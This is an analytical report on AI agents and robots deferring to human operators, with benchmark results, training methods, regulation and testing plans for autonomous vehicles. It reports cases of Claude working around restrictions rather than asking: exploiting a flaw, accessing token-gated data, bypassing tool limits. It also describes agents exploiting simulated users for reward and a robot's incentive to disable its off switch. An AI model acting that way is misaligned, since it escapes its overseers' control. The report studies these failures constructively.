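If the robot is 80% confident in its action, it should defer to the human unless the human errs more than a third of the time. At 99% confidence, a human error rate of just 2% makes acting alone look better. If the robot is 99% confident but the true figure is 80%, it will calculate that it should act alone, even though acting alone is worth 4 and deferring is worth 7.4.

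In the paper's own model of human error, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The human allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U / β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, the human wrongly stops the good action about 12% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only about 2% of the time. If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

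σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises. The first term is therefore large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices depend on what is good for them. The second term is the robot's average loss if the human overrode it at random.

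Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the limit with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler's choice would have little to do with whether the car was driving well.

A robot made as uncertain as possible achieves little, because it cannot tell good actions from bad ones. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. A later analysis, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), proves that if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. The toddler example shows that even an uncertain robot may not leave the switch working.

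The game leaves out several things that matter in practice. It has no penalty for deferring, whereas a real request carries one like c. The human is also the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot had another source, it might do better by disabling the switch, consulting that source and then deciding for itself. The game also assumes that the robot's objective is to benefit the human, which ordinary training does not ensure. An agent trained with a reward that ignores failure has no built-in reason to treat an objection as evidence that it is wrong.

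The game also suggests that a remote robot's stop command should go through a separate circuit or program that the agent cannot modify. Steam and poor cameras make the operator more likely to err, which gives the agent less reason to defer just when the robot may be in trouble. A separate stop would work whatever the agent calculates about the operator's reliability.

### Measuring needed and needless questions

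Trinh and colleagues tested whether agents ask at the right moments. They took 300 tasks that leading models could usually solve, half of them software repairs and half database queries, and removed or obscured information in each. Each task has three to five gaps, which they call blockers. One database task is to count "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick", and others contain contradictory instructions. The agent can question a simulated human, which is a language model with a list of the gaps. This model returns the missing information only if the question targets one of the gaps, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

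The benchmark measures two things. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. The combined score is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The table shows three of the models in the main experiment. A pass means at least one of three attempts succeeded.

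| Model and type of task | Passes with full information | Passes when it has to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

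The pass rates understate how well agents ask questions, because an agent passes a task only if it resolves every gap. If it has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it resolves all four in only 14% of attempts. With three attempts, it resolves all four at least once 36% of the time, close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored on databases.

Newer models have since replaced all of these. On the benchmark's longer leaderboard, GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, so this skill can improve quickly from one model to the next.

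The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task and usually carried on with a wrong assumption. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the problem without acting on it. In 8 of 20 database failures that a language model classified as pursuing the wrong goal or making something up, Claude submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, although it could have asked.

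Most gaps also became apparent only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the task description but could not look at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of what it needs to ask, and the same is likely true of a robot that asks before it has seen the valve.

Ask-F1 is less suitable for hazardous work because it gives a question about a date format the same weight as one about deleting records. Every task in the benchmark also has at least three gaps in its instructions, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent interrupts someone when its instructions are complete. A designer testing a robot's planner should include some tasks with complete instructions and weight each missed question by the damage that failing to ask it could cause.

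### Training with rewards and simulated users

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an openly available language model, to ask questions. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about. Under the per-question rewards alone, asking increases the expected reward if the chance of hitting a gap is above 25%, since 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1 × 0.75. The final reward lowers this threshold to about 15% when a task has four gaps.

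After training on 120 tasks of one type, the model asked better questions and passed more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. The gains are encouraging, but 30 tasks is a small test. The reward function also did not reward completing the task or penalize serious failures, so the model learned to find gaps but not to tell which ones were dangerous.

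The simulated human matters as much as the reward. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes simulated training users ranging from cooperative to vague and emotional. Agents can easily exploit the cooperative ones. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), agents learned to ask whether the user had anything to add, because the simulated user would then reveal the next part of its hidden goal. This generic question earned high rewards but failed on tasks that needed precise questions. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training and kept the ordinary one for testing.

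*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) withheld parts of a full specification and varied how many questions the agent could ask. It then tested the agents with people, measuring both the burden on those people and the quality of the result. An operator with several robots has limited time to answer questions, so a question limit represents that operator better than a simulated user who is always free.

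Users also give incomplete answers. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) imitated this by replacing sentences in a simulated customer's replies with "[inaudible]". The customer did not know what had been lost, like an operator on a bad radio link. On a set of booking tasks, masking each sentence with 40% probability cut a trained 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 85.5% to 74.6%.

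An instruction that replies might be incomplete made the agents ask five times as often after a masked reply, but success rose by only 1.9 percentage points for an untrained model and fell by 1.2 for a trained one. The agents could not tell what was missing, and marked as missing about half of the details they had already received. In replays of 150 dialogues, one request at the right point recovered far more than asking whenever something was inaudible.

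Part of the difficulty is deciding which step deserves the credit. In a common training method called GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces every step of the better attempts equally. A question that obtained a missing date gets the same credit as a pointless repeated search in the same run. Bao and colleagues' method, STAGPO, works as follows:

1. Before each action, the agent writes a hidden note of what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is filling the gap.
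2. The training program finds steps from different attempts where the notes describe the same situation.
3. It gives each of these steps extra credit if its attempt ended better than the average for that situation, and less if it ended worse.

The agent first learns the format of the note from 33 examples taken from its own dialogues. On the booking tasks, STAGPO with the 40% masking reached a success rate of 76.8% with a 2-billion-parameter model and 81.5% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 72.0% and 74.8% for GRPO. These gains are modest, given that three runs of one training set-up differed by up to 6.1 points. UserRL, which started from the same 33 examples, reached 57.9% and 59.1%, so the examples alone do not explain the improvement.

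Instead of learning when to ask, an agent can learn to state its chance of failure, and a line of ordinary code can then apply the threshold. This requires calibrated confidence, meaning that among cases the agent rates at 5%, about 5% really fail. A standard way to train it is to penalise the squared error

(p − y)²

where p is the stated chance of failure and y is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it succeeds. On average, the penalty is smallest when p is the true chance. But for small risks the incentive is weak. If the true chance is 5%, stating 5% brings an average penalty of 0.0475 and stating 1% brings 0.0491. With a threshold of 2%, that tiny difference separates an agent that asks from one that presses on. The designer should therefore check calibration close to the threshold, and not rely on an average over all cases.

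An agent can answer some questions without a human. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* considers an agent that can search for a missing answer itself, for instance in a project's records. If the agent has no other work left, the best policy is to choose between searching again and asking by comparing the number of failed searches with two thresholds. A robot could similarly try a second camera angle a set number of times before calling the operator.

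### How often deployed agents stop

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) has the best public data on how agents behave in ordinary use, which tests with deliberately omitted information cannot show. It covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software vendor Cosmic, which reports figures from the study, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

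| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
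| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic takes Claude's higher rate of stopping on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Claude also did the classifying. Users' most common reason for interrupting suggests that they often had information Claude had not asked for. A count of stops should be accompanied by a measure of missed stops, such as recall in HiL-Bench.

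New users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to monitoring Claude and intervening, which works only while someone is watching.

In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This suggests that few actions needed approval for that reason, but that is still about 8,000 actions, and the percentage doesn't measure how bad the worst of them would be.

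More recent evidence shows agents failing to stop when they should. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude acted on real websites and servers in ways the company had not intended. Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping to ask. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

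The cases show that Claude models still sometimes work around restrictions instead of reporting them, even though Anthropic, a leading AI company, trains them to ask when a task is ambiguous. The cases do not show how common this is, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected. One possible explanation comes from the reward calculation. If training rewards finishing the task and does not penalise the workaround, a model earns more reward by getting past the restriction than by reporting it.

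Anthropic has responded partly with controls outside the model. It has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes an earlier measure, a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Controls outside the model make sense for robots too, because a separate program can call in a human operator when the agent does not.

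### What carries over to robots

The parts of an escalation message, the reward calculation and the two measures of questioning apply to a robot's planner with little change. A badly designed reward can also lead a robot to work around a restriction, such as a locked door or a speed limit near people. The designer should reward the agent for honestly reporting that a job is impossible, because otherwise it will have an incentive to get around the restriction.

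Pausing is where robots differ most. A software agent that stops usually leaves its files as they were. A robot may be holding a heavy load, absorbing radiation or standing in rising water. If waiting itself leads to a failure with probability r, and the human otherwise succeeds, the threshold for asking becomes

f > r + c / (1 + L)

With r = 3%, c = 0.2 and L = 9, the robot should ask only when its chance of failing alone is above 5%. When both acting and waiting are dangerous, it should go to its fallback state first and ask from there. An agent trained in a simulator that freezes while it waits for an answer would learn that waiting carries no risk (r = 0). The simulator should therefore keep the water rising while the agent waits, and its simulated operators should sometimes reply late, wrongly or not at all. The simulated human in HiL-Bench always gives the right answer when it accepts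 a question.

A robot using the pause-and-resume routine for software also needs to check the scene again before it resumes, as it does after any delayed answer. It should discard an approval if the facts behind it have changed.

Checking the result is also harder. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. A robot can rehearse a grip in simulation, but the real valve may still crack on the first attempt. Almost any forceful contact might do lasting damage, so the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions can't be used to estimate how many of a robot's actions need approval.

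Finally, a language model is too slow to guard against physical danger by itself, so the fast monitor still has to stop dangerous movements. The planner can then write the message while the robot is stationary, or while it is leaving if staying still would be worse.

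## Testing handovers and reporting them

A robot's monitor, operators and communication link can each pass their own tests and still fail when they have to work together. Anyone who buys or inspects such a robot therefore has to test whole handovers, from the first sign of trouble until the policy is working again.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Needed takeovers, made and missed | Of the cases where the policy would have failed alone, the share in which human help came in time |
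| Needless requests | Requests in cases where the policy would have succeeded alone, per hour of robot work |
| Time to a correct first action | From the start of the trouble, not from the request, to the operator's first action that a reviewer judges right |
| Human errors | Harmful movements and wrong answers, with separate totals for wrong "Yes" and wrong "No" |
| Premature returns | Returns after which the operator has to take over again for the same reason before the robot finishes its next step |
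| Outcomes when nobody answers | How often the robot reached its fallback state, and whether it was safe there |
| Results for the whole team | Jobs done, damage, and all human hours, including watching, waiting and fetching stuck robots |

For the times, a buyer should ask about the slowest 5% of cases as well as the average.

The first two measures depend on what the policy would have done without help. In a test, the inspector knows this for any fault they planted. For ordinary runs, engineers can restart the policy from the same moment several times in a simulator and count how often it fails.

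Vehicle companies already measure part of this. According to their letters to Senator Markey, Waymo rates its remote agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional rates its agents on whether they resolve a request and how long they take. May Mobility searches its records for sessions that agents could have handled better and turns them into training simulations. None of the seven companies mentions counting the times a vehicle should have asked for help and didn't, although Markey's questions were mostly about the operators. Rating agents on handling time gives them a reason to answer before they have looked properly.

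The invented example below shows how a high success rate can hide poor handovers. Two robots each attempt 1,000 valve jobs.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 980 (98%) | 967 (96.7%) |
| Jobs in which the robot needed help | 40 | 100 |
| Help came in time | 20 (50%) | 97 (97%) |
| Robot stopped safely, job unfinished | 0 | 30 |
| Valve broken | 20 | 3 |

A buyer who looked only at completed jobs would choose A. Its policy is better, since it needs help less than half as often as B's, but when it does need help, half the time none comes and the valve breaks. With the earlier costs of 500 units for a broken valve and 60 for leaving the job to a crew, A's failures cost 10,000 units and B's cost 3,300.

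### A test plan

These tests belong in a mock-up or simulator first. They run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. *Injected faults.* The tester hides faults in otherwise ordinary runs, such as grease on a valve wheel, steam, a smeared lens or a drawing with the wrong valve number. The operator should not know which runs contain one. Runs without a fault are just as necessary, because they reveal needless requests. At least one kind of fault should also be new to the robot's developers.

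2. *Degraded and lost links.* The tester delays, drops and finally cuts the signal, including the video. The cuts should come at awkward moments: just after a command to accelerate, halfway through a switch, or while a load is in the air. The link should also come back unexpectedly, to show whether old commands still run. Zoox's letter states that its vehicles would not act on guidance from outdated pictures if it conflicted with reality. A tester could check such a claim by showing the operator video that is ten seconds old.

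3. *Many requests at once.* Simulated robots can send requests to the real control room. The tester raises their number until waits exceed what the robots' plans allow, then checks whether operators reach the urgent requests first and whether anyone withdraws robots in time. The test should last for hours, since the surge in the San Francisco blackout came about five hours after the first traffic lights failed.

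4. *Operators who have been idle.* The same fault goes to an operator who has just been driving the robot, to one who has had nothing to do for half an hour, and to one who has never seen this robot. The differences in their time to a correct first action show how much time to allow in the robot's plans.

5. *Wrong human answers.* The tester replaces some of the operator's correct answers with wrong ones and watches what the robot does. Waymo writes that it checks in every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths. False statements of fact, like the "No" about the school bus in Austin, need a test of their own.

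6. *Long uneventful shifts.* Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's work 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The tester plants one fault in the last hour of a full shift. A second fault would make the shift eventful, so each shift yields only one result. As a cheaper first check, a company can compare the error rates in the first and last hours of its ordinary shifts.

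After retraining the policy, the developers should repeat at least the tests with injected faults and wrong answers.

### What a clean trial proves

Suppose a robot completes ten test handovers without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

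highest compatible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a robot completes ten test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 26%. A robot that fails a quarter of the time would still pass such a trial about once in 18 attempts.

| Clean runs in a row | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

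A tester needs 299 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%, or 473 runs in total if one fails. For larger trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. AutoIntervene's ten normal runs without a false alarm belong in the first row of the table.

Only runs in which the robot needs help count as handover tests. If that happens in one job out of 20, an inspector would have to watch about 6,000 ordinary jobs to see 299 needed takeovers. Injecting faults is much quicker, but the result applies only to the kinds of fault injected. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent. If one operator closes the same valve 299 times in a week, the trial provides little evidence about other operators and other valves.

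A buyer should ask for the results of every run, including those from abandoned trials. A robot with a 10% failure rate has a 35% chance of completing ten runs without a failure. If the seller can repeat the ten-run series three times and show only the best one, the chance of showing a series without failures rises to 72%.

The same arithmetic applies to miles driven. Nuro's letter reports more than 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents, which supports an at-fault incident rate below about one per 570,000 miles. The figure gives no information about handovers, because Nuro does not state how many of those miles involved a request for help.

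### Why companies keep intervention rates secret

Vehicle fleets produce far more handovers than any trial could. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often their vehicles use remote help and how often that help changes the vehicle's plan. All seven declined to answer, according to his office.

| Company | Reason in its letter |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency "varies" |
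| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, companies have no standard way to measure it, and it is confidential |
| Motional | None |
| Nuro | Details could weaken security, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information |
| Tesla | Skipped the question, and cited trade secrets for unanswered questions in general |
| Waymo | The raw number is "not material" to understanding performance, and it is a trade secret |
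| Zoox | None |

Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. These shares don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. If there were 90 obstacle interactions and 10 others in 2022, the obstacle share would drop to 6% if the others stayed at 10 and the total fell to about 11. It would also drop to 6% if obstacle interactions stayed at 90 and the total rose to 1,500.

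May Mobility's objection about comparability is serious. A Waymo request that the car resolves by itself, a Motional plan that an agent approves and a Tesla that an operator drives out of a dead end are very different events. However, a regulator could fix this by defining what to count. Waymo also has a point that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of safety, since a car programmed to be more cautious sends more requests. It would be more informative to know how many answers changed the car's behaviour and how many of those were wrong, but Waymo withheld those figures too.

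The trade-secret argument is weaker. Competitors could learn something from figures by city and hour, which Waymo already collects to plan its staffing. They would learn much less from one national figure a year, and a regulator could see the details in confidence.

Markey argues for disclosure because frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, and because the public and lawmakers need the figures to judge the risks. He finds Tesla's silence especially worrying because its operators can drive the cars. Cities also need request rates to work out whether 70 agents are enough for 3,000 cars, or how many cars would stop in the next power cut.

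Publishing only the number of requests could do harm, because a company could improve its figure by making its cars request help less often. A useful report would give, for every 1,000 miles, the number of requests that humans answered, answers that changed the vehicle's plan, wrong answers that audits found, and times a vehicle should have requested help but did not. It would also give the longest waits for an answer.

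### Rules in force and proposed

In 2023, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a voluntary best practice on remote assistance. According to Interiano, it distinguishes assistance from driving and covers training and how to respond to vehicles' requests for help. Waymo's account of its TÜV SÜD audit against this guidance includes no error rates or response times, so the audit is stronger evidence that Waymo's procedures are good than that they produce good results.

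Germany regulates remote driving in much more detail. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), the official text of the ordinance, has applied since 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. It covers most stages of a handover:

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before the takeover | The driver passes a breath-alcohol test before the shift and confirms that they are ready, and the system checks itself and the link |
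| During remote driving | The driver is in Germany and drives one vehicle at a time, at no more than 80 km/h, while the control station monitors their attention |
| Slow link | The driver slows down if the delays for picture and command add up to more than 0.2 seconds |
| Lost link, or a driver who is absent or ignores warnings | The vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition by itself |
| Restarting remote driving | Someone has to find and fix the cause first |
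| Afterwards | The regulator receives data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after each fault, near miss, crash or fallback |

The rule for slow links keeps the vehicle from travelling further during the delay than it would have at 0.2 seconds:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 / measured delay

At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the driver has to slow to 40 km/h. If the delay persists, the system repeats the calculation from each new speed, which gives 32 km/h, then about 26, and eventually a very low speed.

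Before approving an operating area, the authorities must test the fallback there under real conditions and check places with poor reception, such as tunnels. The vehicle's owner must also pay for an independent scientific evaluation, with a final report after three years.

Designers of other robots could borrow most of this, but they would need longer recordings. The valve robot's operator took control 48 seconds after the gripper slipped, so a recording that began ten seconds before the takeover would miss the slip. The ordinance applies only to road vehicles, and it exempts the fire service, the police and disaster-relief agencies where their official duties require it.

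California regulates both remote driving and remote assistance. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft from January, separates the two in much the same way as the industry's guidance. The state adopted its final rules on 28 April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them, and the state is phasing some of them in:

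- Remote drivers and assistants must meet licensing and training standards.
- Companies must respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Dispatchers waited far longer than that for Waymo during the San Francisco blackout.
- Within two minutes of an official message, companies must direct their vehicles to leave an emergency zone.
- Companies must report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck.
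- Light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply for commercial use. For heavy vehicles, each figure is 500,000.
- Companies must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe.

Completing 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that a car crashes less often than about once every 17,000 miles, so most of the evidence for safety has to come from the safety case. The DMV's summary does not list requests for remote help among the new reporting requirements. Reports of stuck vehicles should reveal some requests that nobody answered in time, but not cases where a car followed a wrong answer without crashing.

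The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. On 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill that would set standards for operators' location and qualifications, limit latency and require reporting. He also asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices. Of these measures, mandatory reporting would probably help most, since a latency limit would have little effect on remote assistance.

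### California's freeway restriction on Waymo

On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

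KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding that the cars' repeated entries into work zones posed an "imminent hazard". The January draft of the state's rules defines that term as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete, so a regulator can act before anyone has established the cause. The DMV had already imposed restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents on 18 May, but the cars entered a work zone again.

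The DMV did not mention remote assistance in its stated reasons, and nothing published so far shows that it played a part. The public does not know whether the three cars sent a remote-assistance request about the closure or what answer they received. A requirement to report each request and its answer would provide that information.

Waymo's service on ordinary streets continued under the restriction. Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides in its other markets too, as Aguilar Prieto reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), the company stressed that the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and plans to keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car.

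To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes safely. A few successful demonstrations would be weak evidence. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 100, Waymo would need to test them on 299 varied closures without their entering any. For fewer than one in 1,000, it would need almost 3,000.
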